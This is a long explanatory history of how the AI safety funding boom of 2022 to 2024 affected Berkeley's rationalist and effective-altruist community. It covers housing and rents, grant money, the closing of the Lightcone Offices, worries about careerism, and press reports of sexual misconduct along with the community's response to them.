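# How the AI safety boom changed Berkeley's rationalist community, 2022 to 2024

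## Group houses, rents and the arrival of money, up to autumn 2022

The rationalists are a community that grew around the website LessWrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on how to reason well. Yudkowsky also argued early and insistently that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, and many of his readers came to share that worry. AI safety is research and advocacy meant to keep AI from causing a catastrophe. Alignment, its technical side, is the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

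Effective altruism (EA) is a separate movement, dating from the late 2000s, whose members try to do the most good they can with the resources they have. At first they focused mostly on global poverty, paying for mosquito nets and vitamin supplements. By 2022, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022), longtermism had moved from the fringe of the movement to the forefront. Longtermists hold that protecting the far future is a leading moral priority, and they tend to rank the risks from AI and engineered pandemics above malaria.

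Rationalists and effective altruists overlap in their concern with AI. Effective altruists took much of their early thinking on the subject from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley research group that Yudkowsky co-founded, and EA donors later paid many rationalists' salaries. But many effective altruists still care mainly about poverty or animals, and plenty of rationalists never took up EA.

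MIRI, the people who maintain LessWrong, and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on reasoning, all settled in Berkeley. Only CFAR began in the Bay Area, although effective altruists often attribute the cluster to founders who happened to live nearby. MIRI started in Georgia, and LessWrong began as a collaboration between people in different places. MIRI later moved to be near its donors, and the charity evaluator GiveWell moved to San Francisco for the same reason. Google, OpenAI and the university's computer scientists gave later arrivals other reasons to come.

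### Group houses before the boom

In 2017 the Bay Area community had a few hundred people. Rents were high, so many of them shared large old houses, which hosted most of the dinners, parties and new projects. Residents chose one another; in about 2015, for example, the founder of the Bailey, a group house in Berkeley, listed the housemates they most wanted and invited them to start a house together. In 2017 the founder wrote fondly of whiteboards, elaborate home cooking, a confusing internal currency and housemates who would talk for an hour about how communication works before losing their tempers.

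That description comes from an advertisement meant to fill more houses. Four group houses already stood close together on Ward Street, about a mile south of downtown Berkeley, and the residents wanted to turn the cluster into a neighbourhood. They had secured first refusal on four more houses from a single landlord. A five-bedroom house would cost about $5,500 a month, a four-bedroom house $4,200 and a three-bedroom house a few blocks away $3,100, or roughly $1,030 to $1,100 a bedroom. The landlord had not yet priced the last house, which had seven or eight bedrooms. The organisers called Bay Area prices terrible. Strangers could apply, and the organisers conceded that some people found the community hard to enter. They thought a room there might help but gave no guarantees.

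In a later online discussion, someone guessed that half of all rationalist group houses broke up in conflict. Another member strongly disagreed and could think of only one public case of a house that ended badly. This member said that many houses had dissolved at the start of the pandemic because residents disagreed about precautions, and that others had closed amicably because young single people move on. Neither person had counted, but both assumed that tenants changed often, which meant that rooms kept coming free and people who knew the residents heard about them first.

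### The money

Open Philanthropy recommended most large EA grants, with money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy came to AI late, announcing that AI risk would be a major priority for 2016 and assigning one person to it full-time. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* uses a regression covering 107 grants to estimate that annual giving grew by about $9 million a year from 2015 to 2021, after inflation. Growth was uneven, and the straight-line trend, with a correlation of 0.65, accounts for only about 42 percent of the variation between years.

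By 2021, Open Philanthropy's AI grants came to roughly $82 million, according to figures in Inside Philanthropy's *How Effective is Effective Altruism?*. Open Philanthropy recommended more than $400 million across all causes that year, so AI made up at most about a fifth of the total.

A separate team at the same grantmaker worked to recruit people to longtermist work, and its budget bears more directly on who came to Berkeley. Zabel (2022), in *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team*, reported commitments of about $17 million in 2019, $26 million in 2020, $60 million in 2021, and more than $65 million for 2022 by the time she wrote, partway through the year. If the 2021 figure does not overlap with the AI grants, the two total about $140 million. None of these totals covers Berkeley alone, since the grants went to people and groups in many places.

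Zabel, who led the team, also described a change of method that helps explain the influx. She had concluded that committed people's time was scarcer than money, so her team began to judge some grants by how much good work they would produce per hour of staff time. Paying a careers charity to advise people used little money but many hours of skilled labour. Scholarships and short-term grants to individuals cost more for each person who changed career but took fewer of those hours. The team therefore put out open calls, and Open Philanthropy (2023) later reported that such calls had turned up hundreds of promising grants to individuals and small projects during 2022.

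The FTX Future Fund also began making grants that year. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, financed it, and by June it had made 262 grants and investments, by MIT Technology Review's count. In *EA and the current funding situation* (2022), William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of EA's founders, wrote that the fund aimed to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. Using $300 million as a rough guess, he estimated that the fund might account for 30 percent of all the money EA moved that year. He valued Bankman-Fried's fortune at $24 billion and the assets behind Open Philanthropy at $14 billion. He also warned that FTX might crash, which it did in November.

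MacAskill based his case for spending on recruitment on past returns. EA had raised more than $30 billion in potential funding after spending roughly $200 million, a ratio of 150 to 1. Bankman-Fried's crypto holdings made up much of that sum, though MacAskill thought the return looked very good even without them. He also pointed out that the Future Fund had rejected over 95 percent of the applications to its open call.

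### The summer of 2022

Several longtermist programmes chose Berkeley for that summer. The best documented is SERI MATS, a training scheme for alignment researchers with roots in the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. MATS's *Summer 2022* records a cohort of 31 fellows and seven mentors, who worked online for five weeks and then in Berkeley for eight. Good Ventures lists three grants for it totalling $1,008,127, or about $32,500 a fellow. Communal living was part of the design. In *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (2022), the organisers argued that would-be researchers lacked mentors, peers and financial security more often than talent, and that scholars who shared housing and offices would come up with new ideas.

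Other people came without a programme. Bay Area effective altruists regularly told promising outsiders to "come to the bay over the summer", often without saying what for, and one visitor who had taken the advice wrote a post that year explaining why it made sense. The visitor compared Berkeley to an EA conference that never ended, and wrote that eminent researchers were readier to trust someone they met in one of the members' offices, because that person must already have passed several filters to be there. News of grants, jobs and retreats also travelled faster in person, according to the post, and living among people who valued their time highly made it easier to act as though one's own time were worth $100 an hour when it still felt like $20.

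A commenter replied that the post would work as a general guide to social climbing if "EA" were replaced with any other setting that has a status hierarchy. The commenter added that learning how to behave in Berkeley could take time away from learning the mathematics that alignment needs.

In June 2023 the author added that the original had been overconfident. Much of the benefit had depended on access to a good office, particular daily habits and an outgoing personality, and visitors who lacked these often got far less out of the trip. Perhaps as many people disliked the Bay as liked it. Those who disliked it complained of the skewed gender ratio, extreme beliefs and a crowd in which everyone seemed to be the same kind of alignment enthusiast. This is one person's impression, but the author had good reason to defend the first version and chose to qualify it.

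### Finding a room

A guide for visitors, written by two local organisers that summer, has the clearest advertised rents of the period. A private room within fifteen minutes' walk of downtown Berkeley usually cost $1,600 to $1,800 a month. Half of a shared bedroom cost $900 to $1,200, and the organisers warned foreigners that young people in Berkeley often shared. The three houses with known prices in 2017 averaged about $1,070 a bedroom, so a private room in 2022 cost 50 to 70 percent more, and the 2017 average was now the price of half a shared bedroom.

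The comparison is rough because the 2017 prices are what a landlord asked for whole houses of mediocre quality, while the later ones are for single rooms close to the train station and the longtermist offices. Some of the later prices may have included furniture or bills. General inflation also explains part of the gap.

Newcomers found rooms mostly through people they knew or could get to know. They watched a Facebook housing board for East Bay effective altruists and rationalists, joined chat groups, took over sublets, slept on couches or asked a well-connected local. By 2 August 2022 the Lodge, an EA group house, had no space for guests for several weeks and asked people to stop enquiring. One six-bedroom house near the campus had a queen bed and an adjustable desk in every room. Its residents' employers included OpenAI and the university's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and summer interns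 also stayed there. *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* (2023) lists housing, funding and office space among the things MATS provided to its scholars.

Lightcone Infrastructure, the Berkeley nonprofit that runs LessWrong, leased two properties under the name "Lighthouse". According to a staff message from January 2023, reproduced in *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?* (2023), the first had closed by then and the second had a few months left on its lease. The message was written for colleagues who already knew the properties and does not make clear whether people lived in them, worked in them or did both, so they are weak evidence about housing.

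Rent control gave longtime residents an advantage that newcomers could not buy. *Adversity Creates Community*, by a Bay Area writer, explains that rent control limits what a landlord can charge a sitting tenant, so the longer a lease runs, the further its rent falls below the market. That discount disappears when tenants move out in the ordinary way, so members of the community try not to end leases. They announce a departure months ahead, by word of mouth, and a friend takes the place over. The most valuable leases are for large houses and are in one person's name. The writer knew of at least two that had lasted more than a decade, each with a leaseholder who lived in the house and sublet the other rooms cheaply.

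The writer calls this "incredibly pro-social" because it saves friends hundreds of hours of searching, gives people a reason to stay in good standing and provides landlords with tenants whom others have vetted. A reader replied that it benefits only some people. In the reader's view, landlords never get to put the house back on the market, strangers never get a chance at it, and one peer group keeps the difference between the market rent and the legal one, out of sight of anyone who might object. A further reply granted the point about strangers and blamed California's housing laws. That answers the charge of bad faith but doesn't help the people shut out. The objection also applies inside the community, since a visitor with a grant and no friends in Berkeley was outside the network too.

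### Did AI safety money raise rents?

The pressure on Berkeley's rents had causes other than the arrival of well-funded newcomers. Rupanagunta and Fozi (2023) interviewed students and a recent graduate for a campus newspaper article, *Berkeley community faces challenges with increasing rents*. One had moved out after her landlord raised the monthly rent by $1,000. Another said the rent on his apartment had risen by $2,000 in a year, and a doctoral student was spending about 60 percent of her pay on rent and utilities. They blamed growing enrolment and the shortage of university housing after the first year. The article does not mention AI safety. The lease-holding essay does not blame AI money either, and attributes the housing shortage to limits on building.

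Too few people arrived to have moved rents across the city by much. The MATS cohort of 31 was equal to about 0.3 percent of the 11,245 residents of a single census tract, which roughly covers Southside, the student quarter next to the campus. Lightcone's staff estimated that 500 to 600 people used their shared workspace over a year and a half, but this includes party guests and people who already lived nearby.

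It is more plausible that a few dozen visitors with stipends tightened the tiny market for the rooms they wanted. They were all looking for furnished rooms at the same time, for stays of a few weeks or months, within walking distance of two offices and among like-minded people. The full guest rooms at the Lodge fit this account. But nobody seems to have recorded what the same room in the same group house cost before and after the money came, so the effect on the community's own rents is a reasonable guess. Rent control would have protected people with old leases, so any increase would have fallen on those who had just arrived.

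### Unease about sudden wealth

Members of the community were uncomfortable with the money well before FTX failed. The Longterm Wiki lists two widely read posts from the spring of 2022, one by Nathan Young about feeling anxious over the amount of money around and one by George Rosenfeld about what lavish spending might do to EA's image and thinking. MacAskill raised similar worries in May. He recalled a dozen people working in a badly lit basement in 2013, eating baguettes and plain hummus, and admitted that he missed it. He argued that frugality had lost much of its value because time was now scarcer than money. But he feared that visible luxury would repel the morally serious people EA most wanted, and that people would come to believe whatever helped them get funded.

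The most personal account is *My emotional reaction to the current funding situation* (2022). The writer, who lived on a canal boat in Oxford, asked for about £40,000 to study alignment for six months and received the full amount in one payment. It equalled the writer's life savings, and the writer's first response was anger, because years of frugality suddenly seemed pointless. Earlier that year, EA funders had flown the writer to Berkeley for a retreat on community-building. While other guests filled a whiteboard with ways to spend effectively unlimited money, the writer walked out, crossed the road and drank beer with some homeless people in their tarpaulin shelter, then went back to work.

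The post mentioned a price of $500 a night on the hotel room door and a rumour that the community was buying the hotel. Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone, replied that his organisation might be buying the hotel, the Rose Garden Inn, but that it was run-down and had let rooms for as little as $70 during the pandemic. The writer corrected the text. One commenter accused the post of insinuation. A LessWrong moderator defended it as an honest report of feelings and confirmed that EA projects in the area spent very freely, paying around $230 a night for rooms at many events.

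The same moderator thought penny-pinching was the wrong habit for EA in 2022 and worried more about who the money would attract, including grifters. Others thought the change had already begun. One complained, in a post partly reproduced on the Longterm Wiki, that "resume padders" and "career optimizers" were replacing people who cared about the work for its own sake. The writer cited the Atlas Fellowship, which offered $50,000 scholarships with no strings attached, and had heard secondhand of online groups that existed to game grant applications.

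## Professionalization and the closing of the Lightcone Offices, autumn 2022 to spring 2023

People who complained about "career optimizers" were objecting to professionalization, the shift from a community of friends and volunteers to one of salaried jobs, credentials and networking. Lightcone's staff saw this shift unusually closely because they ran a free shared office in Berkeley and decided who could work there.

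### The offices and what they cost

Habryka formed a team in 2017 to revive the LessWrong website. The team opened the Lightcone Offices in August 2021. The next month, it renamed itself Lightcone Infrastructure to cover a wider set of projects, according to *The LessWrong Team is now Lightcone Infrastructure*.

Habryka explained why his team moved from software to office space in an interview with Daniel Filan, the *Filan Cabinet Podcast with Oliver Habryka Transcript* (2023). The team regularly asked users how to improve LessWrong, and more and more of them answered that they wanted collaborators or people to share an office with. Habryka also helped run a grant fund and knew that many alignment researchers worked alone at home with almost no mentoring. He recalled that about half of doctoral students suffered from severe anxiety or depression, and guessed that the figure for these researchers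 was 60 to 70 percent. The pandemic also left him wanting a community that could act together in a crisis.

In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, Habryka and Pace (2023) reported monthly costs of $70,000 for rent, about $35,000 for food and drink and about $5,000 for contractors. These add up to about $110,000 a month, or $1.32 million a year. Staff time, which they guessed at $75,000 a year, brings the total to just under $1.4 million. Some readers mistook the staff figure for a monthly one and used the resulting total of $2.22 million a year when arguing about whether the offices were worth the money.

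In the comments, a member of Lightcone's staff put the project's total cost at closer to $3 million, correcting a reader who had multiplied the monthly costs by eighteen and got about $2.1 million. The staff member explained that the offices had occupied two floors for five or six months, with rent of about $140,000 a month and a bigger food bill. The offices also stayed open for 19 or 20 months. With those corrections, the total comes to about $2.8 million if the food bill doubled along with the rent. Furniture cost perhaps another $136,000, and Lightcone expected to reuse about half of it.

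Part of the rent paid for flexibility. The team had started in a WeWork, which let it open within three weeks, and it put off signing a long lease while it looked for a permanent space. It later estimated that it had paid about one and a half times as much rent as necessary.

The estimate of 500 to 600 users is rough, because Lightcone counted the keycards used each week in 2022 and guests had no keycards. Staff thought guests would add 30 to 50 percent. Habryka later estimated that 100 or more people had more or less permanent access, which works out at roughly $14,000 a year per person. Three AI organisations, FAR, AI Impacts and Encultured, had their main offices there. Visitors could also book a bed for up to three weeks in one of the two Lighthouse properties, which Lightcone ran more like holiday lets than group houses.

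Desks were free, so admission depended on reputation. The staff invited people whose work on existential risk they respected, as well as people in good standing among effective altruists and longtermists, such as those with widely read research or large grants from Open Philanthropy or FTX. They excluded anyone who had broken important norms or whom they expected others to find very unpleasant to work beside. Ben Pace, who ran the offices with Habryka, wrote that good standing had dominated his choices in the final year.

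### Habryka's doubts before FTX fell

In October 2022, a month before FTX collapsed, Habryka wrote a long list of reasons his work might be doing harm. He showed it to the office's members in January 2023. Much of it is about AI. He believed that people worried about AI had produced a substantial share of the progress towards it, and that talk of the danger had made others more eager to race. On that view, an office that helped the field grow could speed up the AI development its users feared.

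Habryka also thought that aggressive EA recruitment had displaced much of the Bay Area's rationality community, which he considered better equipped to think sanely about AI. He was uneasy that people increasingly equated skill in machine learning with skill in alignment. He could follow most conversations between machine-learning researchers but was not one himself, and he admitted to feeling personally threatened. He wrote that his social world was adopting the status hierarchy of a field whose incentives he distrusted.

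Habryka also thought the inner circles had become more closed since more money had arrived and two shared workspaces had opened in Berkeley, his own Lightcone Offices and Constellation. Even though he ran one of them, he still worried about being left out of some important gathering. He had also felt strong pressure to exclude "interesting but socially slightly awkward people" from the Lightcone Offices and had given in, which he now thought was probably a terrible mistake. This admission is more credible than most of his list because he was describing his own decisions and had nothing to gain by admitting them.

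LessWrong was changing as well. Influential people had asked Habryka to delete posts or warn their authors over subjects he thought users would have discussed freely seven years earlier, such as whether OpenAI took alignment seriously. None of these people had first argued their case in the comments. Habryka suspected he had encouraged such requests by making the site look more respectable.

He raised the main objection to his account himself. People often feel alienated when a social world becomes more professional, he wrote, and tend to cling to habits that no longer fit and invent elaborate reasons for preferring the past. He suspected that some of his list came from this. He also reported that many alignment researchers felt they thought better away from Berkeley, but said he did not know whether their work bore this out. He gave no count of the rationalists who had drifted away or of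 the effective altruists who had replaced them, so the claim of displacement is based on what he saw around him.

### What the collapse of FTX added

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, after customers tried to withdraw money that the exchange no longer had. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been the most celebrated donor in EA. Habryka said that he had doubted the movement for some time and that the collapse substantially strengthened his doubts. Until then he had mostly worried about status, recruitment and the direction of research. When a member asked in January how the offices could be doing harm, he began his answer with FTX.

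He told the office's members that FTX's failure was larger than others but grew out of habits he saw across the movement, including a lax attitude to honesty and a readiness to do whatever a crude calculation of consequences seemed to justify. He had a similar worry about Anthropic, the AI company that many people in the community admired or worked for. He did not accuse it of fraud, but its plan depended on trusting its leaders, and he could judge their character only slightly better than he had been able to judge that of FTX's leaders.

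A reader asked how a shared office could contribute to another FTX. Pace described a scenario in which a clever, charismatic person with terrible ethics gets in through their good standing, recruits talented colleagues who expect to do good, and then uses them for something corrupt. The reader thought Bankman-Fried owed his standing to money, which a newcomer would lack. Pace disagreed, saying that Bankman-Fried had spent years around EA, was a vegan with sophisticated ethical views, and had persuaded respected members to work with him. If the offices had existed when Bankman-Fried was starting his trading firm, Pace expected he would have got a desk by asking. Nobody can test that, but it fits the admission rules Pace had described, which favored applicants approved by people who had themselves been fooled.

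FTX's collapse also made money scarcer. Lightcone had received some of its 2022 funding from the FTX Future Fund. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* said Berkeley had a strong but ambiguous status hierarchy in which people felt they had to hold certain views and display "good judgement". The commenter said this had become harsher since FTX fell, because more projects were in danger and more depended on seeming reasonable and competent to others. If so, the loss of funding intensified a competition that the earlier influx of money had started.

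Few senior people wanted to discuss all this in public. Habryka told Filan that anyone who posted about FTX faced a comment section full of angry strangers. He hoped to build a LessWrong feature that would let two people who trusted each other debate for others to read.

### Pace's reasons for closing

Lightcone had planned to move the offices into the Rose Garden Inn. On 26 January 2023, Pace told members that the offices would close instead, with a farewell party on 24 March. He and Habryka agreed on the decision for somewhat different reasons. Habryka wanted to step back from the whole network until he could tell whether supporting it did more good than harm. Pace still thought the offices were worth running for most of their last six months, but believed Lightcone could do something better with its time. He thought that cost had played little part in the decision and that Open Philanthropy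 would have kept paying.

Some of Pace's complaints would apply to any free office. Running two sites would have divided a small team. An office also leaves its managers little room to experiment, because they have promised people desks and have to keep out of their way. SERI MATS had brought in many people for two and a half months at a time, and he would have preferred to meet candidates at a four-day workshop and then back a smaller number of them.

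Pace was more disappointed by how little the members invested in one another. They started few new projects together unless they already had a long history. He took songs, stories and in-jokes as signs that people had put their hearts into a place, and he had felt from early on that nobody would do so at the offices. He saw exceptions, including a series of mathematics talks and the teams working on shard theory, an account of how learning systems come to have values. He thought part of the trouble was that members socialised elsewhere.

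Pace also saw many more careerists and more networking in the offices and at events. He thought many recent effective altruists had no deep passion for doing good and either wanted an interesting, well-paid job among pleasant nerds or had noticed that funders were handing out money on trust. One newcomer was looking for "the next Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano" (Christiano is another prominent alignment researcher). When Pace asked which of Yudkowsky's qualities mattered, the newcomer admitted knowing little about him and having picked up the phrase from a colleague.

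Before the announcement, Pace interviewed the heads of the three resident organisations and 13 other people for about 45 minutes each. One interviewee said they often could not tell whether a newcomer was interested in a piece of research or was trying to learn how the system handed out rewards, because the questions sounded the same. Pace offered this as a sign of careerism, but someone who cannot tell the two motives apart cannot know that the cynical one was common. The remark is better evidence of lost trust, since members had begun to wonder about motives they might once have taken for granted.

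### What people in Berkeley told an interviewer

In February 2023, while the offices were winding down, a visitor came to Berkeley to investigate the pressures of living there, after a friend had spoken of "corrupting forces" in the Bay Area. The visitor prepared questions about when people had found it hard to voice an opinion, which subjects social pressure made it hard to think about, and what alienated them. The visitor held fewer than ten formal interviews and talked more casually with about 30 people, most of whom had some involvement in alignment.

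The published result is 23 short stories from around ten of those people, told under pseudonyms taken mostly from Shakespeare. The visitor worked from notes, chose stories that seemed either typical or surprising, and filled some gaps by interpretation. The speakers then checked the drafts, some thoroughly and others barely at all. Months later, before publication, they also said whether they still stood by what they had said. Their support was unchanged for 11 stories, stronger for three and weaker for six, and they no longer stood by the other three.

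Several stories match what Habryka and Pace described. "Hamlet", a young safety researcher, avoided asking basic questions in case potential mentors and collaborators dismissed him as stupid, though he later endorsed this account less strongly. "Valentine" happened to meet an established professional, who invited him to an after-hours office party he hadn't known about. There, leading researchers gave him useful ideas for his own work, and he compared the encounter to unlocking a new stage of a computer game. He stood by his story, which shows how generous Berkeley could be to a newcomer and how much depended on luck.

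"Brutus" complicates Pace's picture of careerists. He was a young researcher who wanted to do good alignment work and disliked the pursuit of prestige, but he competed with his friends for the same few opportunities. He became sensitive about parties he was not invited to and worried about falling behind if others built up their status and he did not. His account never changed. A sincere person competing like this may ask the same questions as a cynical one, which would explain why Pace's interviewee could not tell them apart.

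The most cynical scene in the collection came from "Ulysses", who had listened at a party while a high-status effective altruist and an acquaintance discussed social tricks for gaining power and ways to look more useful than they were. He later weakened his endorsement and said he no longer thought the incident was representative.

One of the warmest accounts is that of "Romeo", a graduate who came for an AI safety programme. In his first week he felt that he had come home, and the feeling lasted, because the people around him cared whether humanity survived.

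In the three withdrawn stories, a former community organiser thought EA's approach to recruitment was overrated and possibly harmful, a young researcher kept quiet about AI policy because any opinion felt like joining a faction, and another researcher feared that colleagues valued work that was easy to evaluate over work that mattered more. The last two belong to a group of six stories about self-censorship in professional life, and speakers came to endorse three of the other four less strongly. People had second thoughts about their fear of speaking at work more often than about any other subject in the collection. They may have decided that they had exaggerated, or the mood may have lifted as the shock of FTX faded.

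The questions invited complaints, so the stories cannot show how common any of these experiences were. One reader, who had spent up to six weeks at a time in the Bay Area, thought the range of feeling was accurate. The reader said that at nearly every social event more than a quarter of the guests worked in the same office, and more than a quarter were talking about AI or EA at any given moment. Related work in Boston, Oxford and Washington had not taken over the reader's life in the same way.

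### The case for a more professional field

In the closing announcement, Pace wrote that he had learned from his interviews about positive effects he hadn't known of, and that they had made him more hopeful about building something similar in future, but he did not list the effects. A SERI MATS scholar estimated in the LessWrong comments that talking with other alignment researchers every day had made the scholar learn more than three times as fast as working without such contact. Habryka had opened the offices to solve the problem of isolation, and they had done so for at least this user.

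Another reader objected that much of Habryka's list had no clear connection to an office. Habryka thought it unwise to train AI models directly on the internet, for example, but closing a workspace in Berkeley would not stop anyone from doing so. The reader also pointed out that a movement with harmful parts can contain useful projects, and that a list of harms alone was likely to mislead. Habryka and Pace understandably left out the benefits in quick messages explaining a decision to colleagues, but they never published a comparable account of them.

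The sharpest dispute was over Habryka's claim that a substantial fraction of alignment researchers mainly wanted to make the field look legitimate. One commenter put the share at 10 to 20 percent. Habryka replied that he would count everyone working on alignment at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, among them. Rohin Shah, a researcher there, agreed that a fair part of his own work served that purpose and said it was worth doing. But he called Habryka's description of the whole group "pretty wild" and listed its technical projects. Habryka answered that he was talking about motives and had formed his view in conversations with Shah. Another participant suggested that the two sides were counting different people as "the field".

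Shah's position includes a practical argument for professional norms. Companies build the most capable AI systems, so anyone who wants those systems to be safe has to persuade engineers and managers who have never read LessWrong. Credentials and clear, checkable results help persuade them. They also let outsiders judge research without relying on the author's friends, which mattered more once trust had fallen. Even the speaker who feared that colleagues overvalued easily evaluated work granted that such work was often better and more motivating.

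Professional norms can protect people who deserve criticism. In the discussion of the closure, Habryka accused MacAskill of repeatedly trading honesty and the movement's health for popularity. A commenter called the attack shockingly unprofessional. Habryka answered that he had never agreed to those norms and that the incentives against speaking up were already strong. He later spoke with MacAskill and retracted some of the details, though he kept his overall view. More caution would have spared MacAskill some mistaken claims about him, but it might also have kept the criticism private.

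A philosopher who had been at Oxford when EA began there, and who admitted to being biased, questioned whether the older community deserved defending. EA could point to lives saved and campaigns for farm animals, but the rationalists, as a separate group, had few achievements that an outsider could check. Habryka himself said that one of their main effects had been to speed up AI. The philosopher also noted that their circles had produced cults, or accusations of cults, at least three times. The community had no personnel department, and closeness had not reliably kept its members honest or safe.

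Some of the February stories even suggest that Berkeley was not professional enough. "Richard" worried that personal relationships and professional decisions were so closely tied that he couldn't take people's explanations for their career choices at face value. "Fang" feared that he would lose most of his friends if he left EA work. People now had salaries and careers, but they still found job openings at parties and made friends with those who might one day hire them. Open applications and a clearer line between work and friendship would have eased some of these worries, but not Habryka's sense that a community he loved was disappearing.

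The closure changed little for the tenants. One commenter believed that the resident organisations had raised money for a new office within weeks, from the same pool of funders that supported Lightcone. In 2025 another reader asked Habryka why, after those doubts, he was investing in Lighthaven, the campus Lightcone had made out of the Rose Garden Inn. Habryka replied that Lighthaven mostly hosted programmes and had only 10 to 20 permanent residents, all of whom he felt good about supporting. He added that it charged for most things, which he thought made people less sycophantic.

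## Bloomberg's report of March 2023 and the press coverage that followed

On 7 March 2023, Bloomberg Businessweek published an article by Ellen Huet about the treatment of women among rationalists, effective altruists and AI safety researchers. Huet's sources talked about sexual harassment and assault, while the people who spoke to a visitor in Berkeley that February had talked mostly about careers and status.

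Huet interviewed eight women, from newcomers to established members, who described harassment and abuse as distressingly common. Five alleged that men in the community had committed sexual assault or misconduct against them. Some of the women gave their names, and others asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. They also described casual misogyny and repeated invitations from men with partners to join polyamorous relationships. Huet wrote that neither polyamory nor a large age gap is harmful in itself, but several women said that influential older men used both to their advantage.

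Huet argued that a closed social world and a shared mission made complaining risky. The men women met at parties might also be researchers, founders or investors in the field where the women hoped to work. One woman said that after she confronted a prominent AI researcher about sexual abuse, she lost job offers and speaking engagements. People told her that her allegations were bad for AI safety, and one suggested that she kill herself. Rochelle Shen, who had run a group house, recalled a mediator who kept asking her to consider the accused man's career and the consequences for the community.

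TIME had published a similar investigation of EA a month earlier, based on more than 30 interviews, in which seven women described misconduct ranging from harassment to assault. The magazine checked their accounts with other people involved and friends they had told soon afterwards, and against messages and documents from the time. Some of the seven women are also among Huet's eight. Shen, Sonia Joseph and Keerthana Gopalakrishnan appear in both articles, and some of the anonymous women may too.

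The case TIME described in most detail took place in a shared house in San Francisco where about a third of the residents were effective altruists. In late 2021 a woman accused her former boyfriend, one of the house's two leaders, of sexual misconduct. The other leader, a woman who had her own complaint against him, took the accusation seriously and said the residents then turned on her. The residents brought in a mediator. The two women said the mediator doubted them, dwelt on the man's career and advised against going to the police. The man denied both allegations and said his co-leader was using them to keep control of the house. The mediator said the women had misrepresented her. She told TIME that she believed women who reported misconduct, and that she often advised against involving the police because it could retraumatise them. She recommended that both leaders resign, but only the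 man did.

### CFAR and the complaints about Brent Dill

The best-documented case in Huet's article concerns Brent Dill, a rationalist who had volunteered and worked for CFAR. In 2018 two people accused him of abusing them during relationships that began when they were 19 and he was about twice their age. Both said he used drugs and emotional manipulation to push them far past their limits. Huet quoted a CFAR committee's summary of an earlier investigation, which called Dill an ally and "an important community hub and driver". After an outcry, CFAR apologised, disbanded the committee and banned Dill. He did not respond to Huet's requests for comment.

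CFAR later published a long account of its mistakes. In January 2018, one of Dill's former partners had complained about him to a disputes council of three volunteers, one of whom worked for CFAR. In April the council recommended against banning him, and CFAR's leaders agreed. The council had not told them, for privacy reasons, that the complaint alleged abuse. CFAR conceded that its leaders should have been suspicious anyway, because the council's report repeated Dill's stories about himself almost word for word and read like a press release for him.

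In September three public posts set out the allegations. In an email response, the council named the accuser, who had trusted it to be discreet, and wrongly claimed that the posts contained nothing new. CFAR apologised for both errors in its first statement and provisionally banned Dill. It later said it found the allegations credible.

CFAR blamed its failure on a lack of attention to safety and on procedures that a manipulative person could get round. Dill had made friends with its staff and told some of them that he wanted control of the organisation, which they took as an unwanted offer of help. In 2017 CFAR let him assist at a programme for high-school students, although many staff already thought he was sometimes manipulative. He invited a student, a minor, to leave early and join him at Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert. One employee asked the programme's director for permission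 on Dill's behalf before other staff stepped in. By then the student had decided not to go, and later reported no harm.

Members of the community drew opposite lessons from the case. One recalled that almost everyone outside CFAR had demanded that it act, and thought this reflected well on them. Another replied that people who had shown poor judgement kept their positions. Both can be right, since public pressure worked within days but the earlier private complaint had achieved nothing in eight months.

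### Old incidents and new money

Most of the events in Huet's report that can be dated happened before the spending of 2022. Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher who had worked on scenarios of extreme suffering caused by AI, spent three weeks in hospital with delusions in 2017. She partly blamed her job and acknowledged having taken psychedelics. The complaints about Dill came in 2018. Huet also described a dinner at which an older man defended sexual relationships between adult men and girls to Joseph, who was 22. By Joseph's account, the man then followed her home and insisted on staying the night. TIME described what appears to be the same dinner and placed it in New York in 2018.

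The case at the San Francisco house dates from late 2021, when EA money was already growing fast. Gopalakrishnan's experience is the closest to the boom. She moved to San Francisco as the pandemic eased, and told TIME that men at informal EA gatherings tried to draw her into polyamorous relationships three times in one year. In November 2022, after a harassment incident that she chose not to describe, she wrote a forum post arguing that EA's culture put women's safety at risk. Some of the replies disturbed her, and she took the post down.

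The articles are therefore weak evidence that AI safety money caused the abuse. They are better evidence of how a close community handled complaints before the money arrived, and CFAR's explanation of its own failure does not involve wealth. The boom could still have made matters worse. It brought in young people who depended on a few funders and employers, and it made accused men's careers look more valuable to anyone who thought the men's work might save the world.

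Julia Wise, who handled complaints at the Centre for Effective Altruism, told TIME that she had received about 20 a year over seven years, ranging from uncomfortable comments to serious allegations. That figure is an average for the whole movement, so it does not show whether complaints rose as funding grew or how many came from Berkeley. Wise questioned whether EA itself was responsible for misconduct by people who might have attended a single event years earlier.

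### The argument on LessWrong

Many LessWrong users thought Huet's article unfair. One believed that two of her stories concerned the same unnamed man, and complained that she had not mentioned that several rationalist groups had already banned him. On the EA Forum, a group-house resident objected that, without dates, old misconduct looked current and the men involved seemed to still be respected members. A LessWrong moderator pointed out that he had banned Dill from the site, though for related behaviour there and not directly for the allegations.

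Others thought the bans proved less than their defenders supposed, because organisers in other cities often did not know about them and exclusion from one subculture is a mild penalty for assault. One EA Forum commenter pointed out that the best-known cases might not be representative. Women had less to fear from naming the man, and were more likely to do so, if the community had upheld their complaints than if it had met them with hostility. The named cases would therefore look well handled even if many others were not. Another commenter added that some anonymous women might never have reported anything to the community.

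Women in the field disagreed. One alignment researcher said she had never experienced anything close to sexual misconduct in the community and considered the article extremely biased. Another reader replied that abusers choose isolated people and can charm everyone else, so her good experience did not count against the other women's accounts. A second researcher said she had suffered abuse in these communities and found the denials on LessWrong horrifying. She no longer wanted to visit the site, although she valued its technical work. A third agreed that things were bad, "as it is everywhere to some degree", and intended to stay in the field.

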